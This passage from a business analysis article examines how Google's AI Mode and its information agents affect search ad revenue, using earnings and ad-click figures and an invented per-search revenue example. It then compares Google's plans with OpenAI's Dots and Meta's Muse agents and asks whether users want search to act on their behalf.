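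AI Mode wasn't the only reason for that fall. Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, lists several other disappointments. Alphabet earned $2.12 a share when analysts expected about $3.01, and losses on investments accounted for only 55 cents of the gap. YouTube's advertising grew by 9%, less than some analysts had hoped, and Alphabet repeated that its capital spending would rise significantly in 2027.

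Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that people clicked on 8% more ads than a year earlier and that each click cost advertisers 4% more. Together, these match the 12% rise in revenue (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12). Clicks had grown by 11% over the first nine months of the year, so their growth was slowing while the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

One would expect that if more searches were happening in places with fewer ads, or with ads people don't click. The World Cup may be another reason, since people looking up scores rarely want to buy anything. But Google said commercial searches had grown too, so the World Cup is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

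Google can earn less per search without losing revenue overall if the number of searches grows enough. In an invented example, suppose an ordinary search earns 5 cents and an AI Mode search earns 3 cents. If 20 out of 100 searches move to AI Mode, revenue falls from $5.00 to $4.60. If AI Mode also brings in 20 searches that nobody would otherwise have made, revenue rises to $5.20. The example shows why Pichai keeps stressing that AI Mode adds searches.

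Information agents make this problem harder for Google. Someone who searched for flats on 90 evenings gave Google 90 chances to show an ad, while someone with an agent might open only five alerts. Each alert could be worth more than a search, because it reaches a person who is ready to sign a lease. An agent that completes purchases could earn Google still more if shops will pay for sales as they now pay for clicks. Google therefore has a commercial reason to move from agents that monitor information to agents that act on it, whether or not users are asking for them.

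### OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse

Google and OpenAI both want to build agents that run errands. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September for its more expensive plans and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web without waiting for an instruction, send email and buy things, using the accounts a user connects.

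So a Dot is much more like Spark than like an information agent, and its $20 price is almost the same as AI Pro's. Someone who only wants to know when a theatre announces a new show would get little extra by paying for a Dot, because Google's agents will watch for that for free.

Meta's rival is called Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). TechSpot also mentions Muse Charm, a $299 pocket device with its own 5G connection.

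Muse's ten million accounts are a fast start, but people who set up an account won't necessarily let an agent spend their money. AI Mode has a billion monthly users, so Google could put an agent in front of more people in a day than Muse has signed up so far. That reach is an advantage if the agent works well, but a serious risk if it doesn't.

### Do people want Search to act for them?

The best argument for Google's plan is that many errands are dull and people already pay to avoid them. Travel agents, letting agents and personal shoppers make a living from this. Reid complained in March that she had no time to plan a weekend. An alert about a children's event helps with that, but she would still have to book the tickets, put the date in the calendar and tell the other parents. Muse's early numbers and OpenAI's decision to offer Dots on a cheaper plan suggest that plenty of people are at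 least curious.

On the other hand, people can learn how a predictable tool behaves. Someone who types a part number into Google every week knows roughly what will come up and notices when it looks wrong. According to the October document, Search "will get better the more you use it", which also means it will keep changing and work differently for different people.

Reid seems to know that persuading users won't be easy. In an email, she wrote that growth was happening "amidst a backdrop of shifting user sentiment" and mentioned people's "fatigue with low-quality content", according to McNeal. People tired of bad AI writing may still want an agent to book a table. But it is a poor time to fill Discover with more AI writing, and people who distrust an AI summary are unlikely to give the same company's AI their credit card.

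I expect most people to want both, depending on the job.

Many users may want Google's agent to do no more than watch for flats, leaving the viewing and the decision to them, because a bad choice is hard to undo. They may be more willing to let it reorder the same cat food, since the task is tedious, a mistake costs little, and the shop will take back a wrong order.
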